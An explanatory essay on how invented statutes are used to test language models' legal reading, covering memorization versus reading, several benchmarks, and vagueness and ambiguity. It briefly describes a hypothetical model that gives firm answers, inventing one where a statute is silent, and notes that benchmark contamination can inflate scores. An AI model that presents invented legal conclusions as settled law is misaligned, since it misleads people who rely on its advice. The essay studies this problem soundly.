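# What unambiguous synthetic statutes cannot test about faithful legal interpretation

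## Synthetic statutes as tests of legal reading

A synthetic statute is an invented law, written by a person or generated by a program, that researchers use to test how a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude reads legal text. Typically, the researcher gives the model the statute, a few facts and a question, then compares its reply with an answer worked out in advance. Because nobody enacted the law, the model cannot have learned it beforehand and has to work from the text.

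### Applying a rule and interpreting one

A statute is a written law enacted by a legislature, as distinct from other kinds of law such as court decisions and agency regulations. Lawyers cite a statute by its sections, subsections and paragraphs, and a provision is any such part that states all or part of a rule. *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges* (Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2021) treats each subsection as a predicate, which is a statement with blanks for, say, a taxpayer and a year. The statement is true or false once the facts of a case fill the blanks.

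That picture fits the application of a clear rule well. Suppose an ordinance charges ten dollars to anyone who enters a nature reserve after 6 p.m. If Ben walks in at 7 p.m., he owes ten dollars. Working this out takes attention, and a long tax statute with many cross-references can take a lot more, but no one has to decide what the rule means.

Lawyers' stock example of a law that needs interpretation is the one-line rule "No vehicles in the park", which opens the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* (2023), a guide for members of the US Congress. Most readers would agree that the rule bars a minivan. It is less clear whether it bars a bicycle, a baby stroller, a drone, an ambulance on its way to an injured visitor, or a wartime truck that the city wants to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. Even when the facts of these cases are known, a reader has to decide what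 the rule means, and give reasons, before applying it. Because the same rule needs interpretation for a drone but only application for a minivan, the difficulty depends on the rule and the facts together, not on the rule alone.

Careless drafting explains only some of this. The Congressional Research Service explains that legislators often choose general words so that a law will reach situations they cannot foresee, or so that an agency can work out the details. Sometimes a vague phrase is the only one both sides would vote for, and sometimes no one thought of the situation. Anyone who reads real statutes for a living will therefore regularly face cases where it is unclear how the law applies.

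Most work on testing language models in law treats legal reasoning as applying a given rule to given facts, according to *CALRK-Bench* (2026), a set of test questions on Korean law. Its own questions also cover whether the available legal information is enough to support a judgment. *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tasks for language models, does include interpretation. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes this as a separate category from recalling a rule and from drawing the conclusion under a rule given in the prompt.

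### The problem of memorized law

Recall is hard to separate from the other tasks when the law is real. Section 152 of the US tax code lists relatives whom a taxpayer may be able to claim as dependents, and subparagraph (B) of that list reads "A brother, sister, stepbrother, or stepsister". Suppose a researcher gives a model the section and asks whether Dana, Bob's stepsister, falls under (B) when Bob is the taxpayer. The model correctly answers yes.

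A model answering a question about section 152 may have found the word "stepsister" in the text. It may equally have given the answer it would have given without the text, because federal statutes carry no copyright and are on many websites, so section 152 may have appeared many times in its training data. The answer and the score would be the same in both cases.

Current models remember a lot of law. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger et al., 2026) gave models only the citation of a German provision and asked for its wording. On the hundred provisions that German courts cite most, Claude Opus 5 scored about 90 out of 100 for overlap with the official text. Models that recited better also tended to write better examination essays. *GPBam* does not conclude that memory causes the better essays, and a general difference in ability could explain both. Still, memory is a possible explanation for a good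 essay on German public law, alongside reading and reasoning.

Memorizing law can be useful. Good lawyers know a great deal of it by heart, and *LegalOne* (2026) deliberately trains a family of legal language models to memorize statutes, on the view that errors in the statutory text would spread through all the reasoning that follows. But a model that relies on memory can give a fluent wrong answer when the text in front of it differs from the text it memorized, as it will after an amendment, in a neighbouring jurisdiction, or in a bill that has not yet passed. The model's performance on familiar law would not reveal this problem.

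In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) tested GPT-3 on questions about nine sections of the tax code. GPT-3 already knew the code imperfectly, and they knew of no way to measure how much that flawed knowledge affected its score. So they wrote a program to generate statutes that GPT-3 had certainly never seen.

### Pulling reading and memory apart

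A small edit to section 152 can distinguish reading from recall. If a researcher adds "cousin" to subparagraph (B) and asks whether Carl, who is Bob's cousin, falls under it, a model that applies the edited text will answer yes. A model that relies on memory will answer no, because the real subparagraph does not mention cousins. Under the original text, both would give the same answer.

One yes-or-no question proves little, since a model that guesses will be right half the time. The researcher needs many edits to the statute, some that change the answer to yes and others that change it to no, so that a model that tends to say yes gains no advantage. Even a small edit needs care. If the researcher deletes "stepsister" but leaves "sister", someone can argue that a stepsister is a kind of sister. The question then tests interpretation instead of whether the model reads the text.

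The other approach is to invent the law outright. Consider this one:

> Section 4. A person who keeps a portle must register it by 1 March.
>
> Section 5. A "portle" is a boat longer than six metres.

If a synthetic statute requires owners to register any "portle", and defines the word to include boats eight metres long, then Ana must register her eight-metre boat. Legal knowledge doesn't help a model reach this answer, because "portle" is a nonce term, a made-up word with no meaning beyond the test's definition.

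Altered and invented statutes test slightly different things. When a statute has been altered, a wrong answer that matches the old law suggests that the model relied on memory instead of the text. An invented statute leaves the model no relevant law to remember, so a wrong answer points to a failure in reading. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) describes a milder version of this approach for court decisions, in which the names and citations of real cases are replaced with artificial ones while the legal reasoning is left unchanged. This removes the most obvious cue, though a model might still recognize the argument.

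The correct outcome under a newly revised statute is often missing or ambiguous, as Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *LawShift*. They revised real statutes in 31 ways to see whether models that predict court judgments would adjust. Because they could not simply look up the right judgments, they compared a model's predictions before and after each revision and asked whether the change was the one the revision logically called for. Someone who invents a whole statute can avoid much of this problem by writing it clearly.

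### What counts as a faithful reading

A faithful reader must read the text instead of reciting from memory, but can read the right text closely and still claim too much for it. Faithful reading here means reaching the conclusion that the text and accepted interpretive method support, no more and no less. A reader who adds an exception for Ana because the deadline seems harsh goes beyond the text, as does one who brings in a grace period from a real boating law. A reader who answers Ana's question with a page of hedges and advises her to consult a lawyer claims less than the text supports, since sections 4 and 5 settle the matter.

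The standard closely resembles the prevailing view in American legal thought. According to the Congressional Research Service, that view holds that judges act as "faithful agents" of the legislature and may not replace its choices with their own policy preferences. To interpret a statute, they consider its ordinary meaning, the surrounding provisions and the law's purpose, and they apply conventional presumptions about how legislatures write. The definition therefore mentions method as well as text.

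It is also the weakest point in the definition, because lawyers do not agree on one method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation* acknowledges several competing theories of interpretation, and the Congressional Research Service reports that jurists dispute both the validity and the content of some of the standard presumptions. For a great many questions, every respectable method gives the same answer. Where the methods diverge, the case is contestable, meaning that competent readers of the same text defend different answers. A model that presents one of those answers as what the law plainly requires overstates what its materials support. The faithful response sets out which readings are open and what each depends on.

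Sometimes the materials support no answer. Faithful reading then calls for an abstention, in which the model declines to give a definite answer and explains why. The explanation matters because a model can say "I cannot say" without reading the statute, but only a model that has read it could report that "section 4 sets a deadline for registration, but neither section fixes a penalty for missing it."

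A lawyer may object that a model should not be allowed to answer that the law is unclear, since courts may not. In 1821 the US Supreme Court declared that, whatever the doubts in a case, "we must decide it, if it be brought before us". Linna and Linna (2025) make the more general point in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that a judge may not answer *non liquet*, "it is not clear", even when the law has a gap.

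A judge's office requires a decision even when the statute does not address the question, but that duty does not put an answer in the statute. A judge who fills the gap by analogy from a related provision is making a choice, must give public reasons for it, and may be reversed by a higher court. A model explaining the law to a boat owner has no authority to make that choice for anyone. If it presents the choice as something it found in the statute, the owner is worse off than if it had said that the statute does not settle the question.

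The objection does matter for how test questions are worded. Linna and Linna note that a court can sometimes dismiss a claim because no provision supports it. So if the town sues Ana for a penalty that the statute never mentions, "who wins?" may well have a definite answer, Ana, even though "what penalty does the statute set?" has none. Test writers who don't make clear which question they mean will mark some faithful readers wrong.

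### Why clear statutes are convenient, and what they omit

Every test needs an answer key, the set of responses counted as correct. The key for the portle law is easy to write because the statute is fully specified, meaning that every question on the test has exactly one answer that follows from the text. A short program can therefore compute the answers, generate thousands of new statutes with different words and numbers, and grade the replies without a lawyer. Blair-Stanek and colleagues built their statutes from bare definitions to avoid ambiguity. That is a sensible choice for testing whether a model can follow an unfamiliar text, because nobody can defend a wrong answer as a reasonable difference of opinion.

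Unambiguous statutes leave several ordinary parts of a lawyer's work untested. Words like "vehicle" and "reasonable" have open texture, meaning that their application is certain in some cases and uncertain in others. If a statute uses such a word and a question asks about an uncertain case, whoever writes the answer key has to draw a line that the text does not draw. Whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers an ambulance calls for a purposive reading, which interprets a provision in light of what the legislature meant it to achieve. To write a key for that question, someone has to decide how far a statute's purpose can justify departing from its plain words.

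The conventional presumptions mentioned above are the canons of construction, rules of thumb for interpreting legal text. One of them holds that a complete list excludes whatever it leaves out. Linna and Linna observe that it can be unclear whether the legislature meant a list to be complete. Until someone decides that, the canon gives no result, even though it seems mechanical enough for a program to apply.

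Conflicts and gaps can prevent the program from deriving a single answer. In a norm conflict, two provisions apply to the same facts and require incompatible results, so a program that follows both will derive both "must" and "must not". It needs a priority rule, such as one that the later law prevails, but the statute may not contain one. A gap is a question within the law's subject matter that its provisions do not answer, so the program derives nothing. If the answer key has no entry for an abstention, the author must either drop the question or count an invented answer as correct.

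Leaving all this out affects what a score can mean. Suppose two models handle clear rules equally well, but only the first tells its user when a statute leaves a question open. The second answers every question with a firm yes or no, and makes up an answer when the statute doesn't supply one. Both models would earn the same score on fully specified statutes, because a firm answer is always correct there. If anything, the second would have a small advantage, since it would never raise a doubt where there is none.

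Researchers invented statutes because tests on real law could not show whether a model was reading the statute or remembering it. Tests that use only clear invented statutes have a similar limit. They cannot distinguish a model that reads faithfully from one that reads clear rules correctly but answers everything else with equal confidence. What does a high score on such a test show about a model, and what would a test have to include to show more?

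## How a fully specified statute is built and what a score on it shows

To test GPT-3, Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote a program that generates statutes simple enough for anyone to work through by hand. Working through one is the quickest way to see which legal skills such a test can measure.

### Building a law out of definitions

Every rule in these statutes has the form "A implies B", so anything that is an A is also a B. Real laws contain plenty of such rules. For example, section 152(a)(1) of the US tax code makes every "qualifying child" a "dependent". The program starts with a single term, chooses a few terms that count as instances of it, then chooses a few instances of each of those, and so on. This produces a tree of definitions, which the program prints in the numbering style of the US Code.

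Two numbers fix the size of the tree. The width is how many terms fall directly under each defined term. The depth is how many times a reader can apply "A implies B" on the way from the bottom of the tree to the top. Here is one of the 2-wide, 2-deep statutes, in condensed wording:

> Section 1001(a). An "infarber" is any purentiable or any digirderasters.
>
> Section 1001(b). A "purentiable" is any packle or any amperseced.
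>
> Section 1001(c). A "digirderasters" is any artion or any irtityrating.

The model also receives one fact, that Emma is an artion, and one question, whether section 1001(b) applies to her. The word "artion" appears in subsection (c), so Emma is a digirderasters, and subsection (a) makes every digirderasters an infarber. Subsection (b) covers only the packle and the amperseced, and nothing establishes that Emma is either, so the answer is no.

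A program finds the same answer by checking whether the path from "artion" up to "infarber" passes through "purentiable". The person in the question always falls under the top term, so the answer depends only on the route. A statute with width *w* and depth *d* has 1 + *w* + … + *w*^(*d*−1) definitions and *w*^*d* undefined terms at the bottom. Emma's statute has three definitions and four bottom terms, and a statute with width 3 and depth 3 has 13 definitions and 27 bottom terms. Many sections of the US Code also have five levels, but they aren't symmetrical.

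Some of the statutes used nonce terms like these, and others used random ids such as "s88".

### What GPT-3's scores meant

In the first round, GPT-3's prompt contained the statute, the fact, the question and the phrase "Let's think step by step", which had improved its reasoning on other tasks. The prompt included no worked examples (a zero-shot test). GPT-3 answered 78% of the questions correctly on 2-wide, 2-deep statutes and between 66% and 77% on larger ones. Guessing would have scored 50%, because half the correct answers were yes and half were no.

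Emma's case was one of the failures. GPT-3 correctly wrote that an artion is a type of digirderasters, but wrongly concluded from this that section 1001(b) applied to her. In the 9,000 runs with nonce terms, Blair-Stanek and colleagues counted 2,272 errors. In 2,204 of them, GPT-3 said that a provision applied when it did not, and in only 61 it made the opposite mistake. About 4,500 of the questions called for a no, and GPT-3 got roughly half of those wrong, which is close to chance, while it got almost every yes question right. Its overall score, in the seventies, does not show this difference.

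The layout of the statutes made little difference to GPT-3's accuracy. It answered 6,537 of 9,000 questions correctly when given the statutes, and 6,562 when given the same definitions as plain numbered sentences. The wording of the question mattered much more. On the smallest statutes, accuracy was 77% when the question asked whether a subsection "is applicable to" a person, but 52% when it asked whether the person was an example of the statute's top term, such as "infarber", "as per" the subsection.

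In a second round, the prompt included two solved questions about a different part of the same statute, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. Accuracy rose to 100% (1,000 of 1,000 questions) on 2-wide, 2-deep statutes. It was 97% on 4-wide, 2-deep statutes, 87% on 2-wide, 3-deep ones, and 81% on 3-wide, 3-deep ones.

The examples showed GPT-3 how to trace a term through the definitions and what the researchers meant by "applicable", but gave no information about the provision in question. On the smallest statutes, much of the original failure probably came from confusion about the question, since rewording it changed the score so much. The drop in scores on deeper statutes is better evidence that GPT-3 was weak at following a chain of definitions.

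These results are too old to show what current models can do. The design is still worth studying because its limits would apply equally to a model that scored 100% on statutes of every size.

### Why interpretation cannot come up

A statute made only of positive definitions cannot contradict itself. Each rule can add a label to Emma but none can take one away, so no two provisions can require incompatible results. The statute cannot contain exceptions either, because an exception needs a "not" or an "unless". The provisions also define terms without imposing any duty, so nobody has to do anything about being an infarber. A reader cannot guess why a legislature would have wanted the category, and so has no basis for a purposive reading.

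The facts are equally restricted. Emma is already labelled with a word that the statute uses. A real client might explain that she lives on a barge whose engine was sold years ago, and her lawyer would have to decide whether that makes it a "vessel". In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) make the broader complaint that experts have usually tidied the facts in legal benchmarks in advance, so the scores show the upper bound of a model's performance. People without lawyers tell rambling stories, leave things out and mix in popular misconceptions about the law, and a model meant to help them has to cope with that. The statute generator takes the tidying as far as it can go, because the only fact it supplies is the classification that a lawyer would have to argue for.

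The only accepted answers are yes and no. After GPT-3 had reasoned about a question, the researchers sent its response back with the words "Therefore, the answer (Yes or No) is" and recorded what followed. A model could not be marked correct for answering that the statute was unclear.

Even the clear "no" in Emma's case depends on an assumption the statute doesn't state. An artion could also be a packle, just as a plumber could also be a parent, so the answer is no only if the reader treats whatever the facts leave out as false. That is a sensible convention for a puzzle with one fact, and most readers adopt it without noticing. Prolog, a programming language for logical rules that researchers often use to compute legal answer keys, also treats a claim as false when it cannot prove it. Still, a fully specified statute gets its single answers partly from conventions about how to read the question.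 Some rule puzzles relax those conventions by accepting "unknown" as an answer or by including rules that conflict, but this one does neither.

### What a made-up word gives up

Nonce terms guarantee that the law is new by removing the ordinary meaning that interpretation works on. Someone who reads "vehicle" already knows hundreds of examples, has some idea of what vehicles are for and why people might want them out of a park, and can tell that a minivan is a better example than a stroller. Interpreting the word means deciding which parts of that knowledge matter for this rule. The word "artion" comes with no examples, and it has no borderline cases because the only artions are the people who meet the statute's test.

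The experiment suggests that the nonce terms worked only as labels. GPT-3 scored about the same whether a statute used pronounceable words or ids. It scored 78% with both on the smallest statutes, and 70% with words and 68% with ids on 3-wide, 2-deep ones. Together with the similar scores on plain sentences, this means the test measured how well GPT-3 followed definitions in general, and nothing in the results was specific to law.

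Removing ordinary meaning from a statute can also make a model look worse than it is. Blair-Stanek and colleagues modelled their set-up partly on work by Saparov and He, who found that GPT-3 reasoned worse about subjects that overlapped less with its real-world knowledge. A low score on a statute about infarbers might therefore understate how well a model would follow an unfamiliar rule about boats.

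No choice of vocabulary can make a statute completely new and also keep the full ordinary meaning of its words, but a test writer can keep some of that meaning by using ordinary words in a new rule. The earlier definition of a "portle" as a boat longer than six metres does this. Nobody can know the rule beforehand, but "boat" is an ordinary word, so a question about a houseboat on concrete blocks would call for interpretation. However, the model can then also draw on what it has read about boats, including real registration laws, so the test writer can no longer be sure where an answer came from.

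### Tax law with the ambiguity removed

The StAtutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA) carries more of that risk. It consists of nine sections of the US tax code and 376 short cases about taxpayers. In 276 of the cases, the model has to say whether a statement about the case follows from the statute. In the other 100, it has to work out how much tax someone owes. Because its words and provisions are real, SARA has features that the nonce statutes lack, such as negation, cross-references, dates and sums of money.

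SARA's creators chose the material to avoid ambiguous terms and translated the statutes, facts and questions into Prolog, which answers every question correctly. Blair-Stanek and colleagues contrast this with *Nix v. Hedden*, in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were "vegetables" under a customs statute.

The people who built the test nevertheless had to interpret the nine sections to write the Prolog. Holzenberger and Van Durme note that many references between provisions are only implicit, and that resolving some of them took guidance from Treasury regulations. Because that interpretive work is already done, a model needs only to reach the same result.

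GPT-3's best score on 100 of the yes-or-no cases was 71%, compared with 59% for the best earlier system. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested a dozen newer models and found that Gemini 3 Pro answered about 95% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and GPT-5.1 about 94%. Computing the exact tax was harder. GPT-5.1 did best at 82%, and GPT-4o scored only 10%.

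They also checked whether the models had seen SARA before. In a multiple-choice quiz, each model had to pick the original wording of a SARA case from among close paraphrases. They corrected the scores for chance and for a model's preference for certain positions in the list, so a model that had never seen the cases should score around zero. Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90%, GPT-5.2 at least 64%, and GPT-4o about 25%.

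To test whether models that recognized SARA were also relying on memory to answer it, Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed the numbers in the statutes, the cases, or both, and recomputed the answers with Prolog. On yes-or-no questions that involve numbers, GPT-5 fell from 98% to 73% when both had changed, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 99% to 75%. GPT-4.1, which had recognized far less of SARA, rose from 80% to 84%. When the researchers only paraphrased the cases that need no arithmetic, accuracy hardly changed.

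Some of the drop comes from harder arithmetic rather than lost memory. When the researchers changed the numbers in a case, the false statements gave an amount only 1 to 5% away from the correct tax, so a model had to calculate precisely to reject them. But GPT-5's score still fell 13 points when they changed only the statute and kept the original cases. Prior exposure may therefore plausibly explain part of a high score on real tax law, so the original reason for inventing statutes still holds.

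In one arrangement in the same study, the models only translated the facts into Prolog, and a Prolog program with a human-written version of the statutes drew the conclusions. GPT-5 then scored 95% on the number-based yes-or-no questions, whether or not the rules had been altered. This suggests that it could extract the facts well enough and that its remaining errors under the altered rules came from the calculation or the logic. Neither arrangement tested whether it could produce a sound reading of the statute by itself, since a person had already supplied one.

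### Bankruptcy law on demand

*OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) generates its questions from real bankruptcy law. A person who files for bankruptcy in the United States may keep certain property from creditors under rules called exemptions, such as one that protects up to $4,450 in a motor vehicle. The researchers encoded the federal exemptions and those of five states, and labelled more than 500 assets with the exemptions that cover them. A program combines these into new cases and computes the best answer. The benchmark has 9,765 samples.

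A model has to use where the debtor lived during the 730 days before filing to work out which state's law governs. It must then match each asset to the exemptions that cover it, apply the dollar limits, and distribute the exemptions so that creditors get as little as possible. The facts describe assets in everyday terms, such as a woven wall hanging or a Bluetooth speaker, so the model must classify them itself, which the nonce statutes don't require. Some cases also contain irrelevant details or somebody's unfounded opinion about what is exempt.

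Servantez and colleagues removed anything that would make the classification debatable. They left out exemptions that depend on subjective standards, such as whether an item is "reasonably necessary", and most that depend on complex attributes of the debtor, such as disability or profession. They deleted references to outside law or pasted in the relevant text, and dropped any provision that their code could not express. They say that they aimed to build hard problems with objectively correct answers, and that the result does not reflect the ambiguity common in practice.

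The problems are hard. The score is an F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it found. On the final task, the complete distribution of exemptions, GPT-5 scored 0.93 at the basic level and 0.40 at the advanced level. None of the 13 models scored above 0.63 on any task at the advanced level.

Much of OpenExempt's difficulty comes from length and calculation. The strongest models ignored irrelevant statements in simple tasks, but the same statements caused errors when the models had to distribute exemptions across a whole estate. Models made few errors tracking where a debtor had lived when there were one or two homes, but many when there were four. A low score is good evidence that a model makes mistakes in long legal calculations. It reveals little about how the model would argue that something is "reasonably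 necessary", because the debtor never has to show that.

### Common, rare and invented rules

US states often answer the same legal question differently. In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, Doyle and Tucker use these differences to test whether models read the rule they are given or rely on familiar law, without inventing any vocabulary. For each of three topics (damages, hearsay evidence and agreements not to compete with a former employer), they gave models a rule that most states follow, a rule that few follow, or a hypothetical rule that no state has adopted. The models applied the rule to one of 8 to 12 short fact patterns, each written so that changing the rule changed the outcome.

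Doyle and Tucker found that models did best with majority rules and worst with minority ones, with hypothetical rules in between. If a model simply applied the rule in front of it, its accuracy should be about equal for all three. If it did better with rules it had seen more often, it should do worst with the hypothetical ones. Doyle and Tucker explain the results as interference, in which a common rule makes it harder for a model to apply a rarer one that contradicts it.

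The ordering is tentative because it rests on only a few dozen fact patterns. If it holds, an invented rule may be easier for a model than a real rule that goes against the majority, so a good score on invented law could overstate how well the model will do in a state with unusual law. An infarber statute would be especially unlikely to reveal the problem, because there is no familiar law for it to contradict.

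Doyle and Tucker keep ordinary legal language, but like the other researchers they wrote facts that lead to a certain result under each rule.

| Test | What it adds to bare nonce definitions | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SARA | Real words, negation, cross-references, dates and sums | Ambiguous terms |
| OpenExempt (Servantez and colleagues) | Facts in everyday language, rules that compete for the same asset, irrelevant details and opinions | Subjective standards, outside law, provisions that the code cannot express |
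| State-law rules (Doyle and Tucker) | Ordinary legal language, interference from familiar law | Facts whose outcome is uncertain |

### The case for testing clear rules

Fully specified statutes are still useful tests. Much of the law consists of deadlines, rates, thresholds and definitions, and people lose money when someone applies them wrongly. If a model answers that Emma is covered by a provision that doesn't mention her, it has failed at something every lawyer must be able to do, and its answers to harder questions would deserve little trust. Failure on these statutes is stronger evidence that a model can't handle harder questions than success is that it can. But the evidence from failure depends on the model having understood the question, which GPT-3's sensitivity to phrasing puts in some doubt.

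Answers that a program can check can also be used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that earned a reward. This requires a reliable way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Proof-checking software provides one for mathematics, and Heydari and Leowald (2026) argue in *Closing the Loop* that law could have one too. They propose having a language model translate statutes and precedents into a formal language and a separate program check the translation and report errors. That check would also supply the reward.

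Heydari and Leowald's formal language extends Catala, a programming language designed for statutes, in which a general rule comes with a list of exceptions. If exactly one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If two apply, it returns a conflict error. If none applies, it returns the rule's result when the rule's own condition is met and an "empty" error when it is not, which they read as a gap in the law. Law can therefore be machine-checkable without having an answer to every question. The tests above have single answers because their designers chose that restriction.

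Part of the proposal already works. Heydari and Leowald cite a study in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala with valid syntax 88.8% of the time, and report that writing rules in Catala helped uncover a bug in the software that calculates French family benefits. But a program with valid syntax can run perfectly and still misstate the statute. The checker can guarantee that a conclusion follows from the formal version of a law, but deciding whether that version captures the law requires interpretation.

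Heydari and Leowald limit the guarantee of a correct result to what they call bound determinations, such as deadlines, tax computations and eligibility rules, which leave no room for competing interpretations. For questions that require judgment, they offer a weaker check that the argument covers every required step and that each deduction is valid, though reasonable people could still dispute the premises. Rewarding only bound determinations also carries a risk, because a model trained on thousands of legal questions that all have definite answers may learn to expect one.

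### How much of law is like this?

In *The Measurement Gap in the Automation of EU Law*, Finck (2026) argues that no existing benchmark can show whether a model performs doctrinal legal reasoning, which she regards as the interpretive core of legal work. She says most evaluations measure ancillary tasks of the kind that paralegals do. She also contends that the EU AI Act's requirement of "appropriate accuracy" from high-risk AI systems in the judicial domain can have no practical content until someone builds the missing benchmark.

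"No existing benchmark" is a strong claim. LegalBench contains tasks that its creators class as interpretation, so whether the claim holds depends on how much a task must demand to count as doctrinal reasoning. The claim is clearly true of the tests in this section, because their designers deliberately removed the interpretive questions.

Putting those questions back means that a program can no longer grade the replies by computing the answer. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, gives reason for caution about using other language models as graders instead. The model graders agreed with one another much more than with trained human annotators, so their agreement could easily be mistaken for accuracy. They were also too generous in grading the hardest step, proportionality, the test of whether a restriction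 on a right goes further than its aim can justify.

How much the gap matters also depends on how often the law leaves the answer open, and nobody has a good estimate of that. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Judges tend to say that only a small minority of their cases are hard, but economic theory predicts that most litigated cases are hard, because parties who can both foresee the outcome have a strong reason to settle. Researchers have tried to estimate the share of hard cases from the rate of dissenting votes, but Fischman (2021) showed that the share of easy appeals cannot be worked out from dissents.

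Lera and colleagues sampled 102,721 civil cases from 12 US states, trained a forecasting model on the earliest 80% of them and tested it on the rest. For each document filed, the model estimated whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was on record at that point. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. For about one document in twenty, the model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, and those forecasts were right at least 95% of the time.

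One in twenty is a lower bound on the share of easy cases. An outcome may be hard to forecast because the law is unclear. But it may also be hard to forecast when the law is clear, because the facts are disputed, a witness might not be believed, or the parties know things that the record does not contain. The figures do not separate these causes, so they don't show that most lawsuits raise questions of interpretation.

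Lawsuits are also an unrepresentative sample of legal questions. When Ana reads that she must register her boat by 1 March and does so, no court hears about it. Clear rules surely settle a very large, though unknown, number of questions without a lawsuit. A high score on a fully specified statute is relevant evidence for software that reminds boat owners of their deadlines, but much weaker evidence for software that advises on business or property disputes, which were among the hardest for Lera and colleagues to forecast.

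## Words with unclear boundaries

Legislatures often have to use phrases such as "reasonably necessary", which a test designer can leave out. Everyday nouns also have unclear boundaries, and the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known explanation of why.

### The core and the penumbra

Hart introduced the example of a rule against vehicles in the park in a 1958 essay. He called the plain cases, such as a car, the core of the word's meaning, and the doubtful ones, such as a toy car, its penumbra. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this uncertainty at the edges of general words their open texture.

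People learn a word like "vehicle" from standard examples. An electric toy car has wheels and a motor like a family car, but it is slow and quiet, and a child drives it. A reader cannot tell from the word alone which of these features matter. Hart argued that lawmakers cannot settle this in advance because they have not decided what they want in situations they haven't foreseen. A council that bans vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have considered how much quiet it would give up to let children drive toy cars.

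Defining a word can settle some cases, but it can also move the penumbra without removing it. Suppose the council defines a vehicle as "a wheeled machine that carries people or goods". The ban now covers bicycles and leaves out sledges, but someone has to decide whether a suitcase on wheels is a machine.

Lon Fuller replied to Hart that readers need to know a rule's purpose to recognize even its core cases, and philosophers still dispute whether penumbral cases have right answers. A test writer can use Hart's distinction without settling either dispute, by asking about both core and penumbral cases of the same word. A model misreads the rule if it treats the minivan as a doubtful case or the toy car as a clear one.

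### Vague words, ambiguous words and standards

Words can be unclear in different ways, though lawyers often call any unclear word "ambiguous". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a word as ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, and as vague if it has one meaning with an unclear boundary. "Tall" is vague because no particular height makes a person tall. "Harmful" is both ambiguous and vague. It can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a reader who settles on emotional harm still has to decide how much distress counts as harm.

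In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the ambiguity was whether tomatoes counted as fruit or vegetables. The Tariff Act of 1883 put a duty on imported vegetables but not on fresh fruit. John Nix, who had imported tomatoes from the West Indies, sued the customs collector in New York to recover the duty he had paid. His lawyers read out dictionary definitions, and two experienced traders testified that "fruit" and "vegetables" had no special meaning in their business. The Supreme Court ruled against him. It agreed that tomatoes are botanically the fruit of a vine, but held that the tariff used the words in their everyday sense, and people ordinarily call tomatoes vegetables and eat them with the main course, not as dessert.

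The tomato is an easy case once a reader has chosen the botanical or the everyday sense of "fruit". A test item for ambiguity should therefore keep the tomato and change the text around "fruit". The everyday sense fits better in an invented tariff that lists "fruit, pastries and other desserts", while the botanical sense fits better in an invented plant-disease rule that lists "roots, stems, leaves and fruit". A model that uses the context should answer that the plant-disease rule covers tomatoes as fruit and the tariff does not.

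Testing how a model handles a vague word requires a series of cases under one unchanged text. Suppose a law requires owners to register any boat longer than six metres. A researcher could ask about an eight-metre houseboat that cruises every weekend, one that floats but has no engine, one that has spent the winter on concrete blocks, and one that has stood on blocks for ten years with a garden around it. Nobody can say exactly where in this series a houseboat stops being a boat. But if a model says that the houseboat in the garden is a boat and the one without an engine isn't, it is applying the word inconsistently. A program can check for such reversals without anyone deciding the middle cases.

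Evaluative standards such as "reasonable" are also difficult to test, because two people can agree on the facts and the word's meaning but weigh the considerations differently. If a law requires owners to moor "at a reasonable distance" from swimmers, a test writer can't give the correct number of metres. She can still predict the direction of a change, much as Han and colleagues did for revised statutes. The distance should not shrink if the swimmers are small children, and it should stay the same if only the boat's colour changes.

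### Asking a model for the ordinary meaning

American judges often try to read a legal text as an ordinary speaker of English would. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested during a hearing that the most useful method would probably be to poll 100 such speakers. Federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance for it covered installing an in-ground trampoline. He reasoned that language models learn from such a wide range of writing that they can predict how people ordinarily use words.

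*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea on 138 short insurance disputes. Each one quoted a definition from a policy and described a loss, such as damage to a GPS device that was in a car during an accident. An earlier survey had asked more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States whether the policy covered these losses, and collected about 30 answers per dispute. The researchers gave the same disputes to 15 models, from the small, old GPT-2 to GPT-4.

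They asked about every dispute in nine ways. In the simplest version, they asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no". In others, they put "no" before "yes", asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered the two answers as options A and B in either order. Only the wording of the question changed, so a model with a stable interpretation of the policy should have reached the same conclusion every time.

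Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute produced the same conclusion under all nine wordings. Some models hardly responded to the facts: when asked the plain yes-or-no question, three of the 15 gave the same answer to all 138 disputes. With the largest Llama models, changing "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered" moved the share of "covered" conclusions by about 45 percentage points. A lawyer who wanted a particular answer could keep rewording the question until the model gave it.

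The figure of nine understates how consistent the better models were. GPT-4 reached the same conclusion under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. Some of the questions would also confuse a careful person, such as whether one *disagrees* that somebody is *not* covered, and the people in the survey were not asked them. The experiment therefore partly measured difficulty with negation. But when the researchers excluded the four most disruptive wordings, the remaining five still produced a unanimous conclusion only a third of the time.

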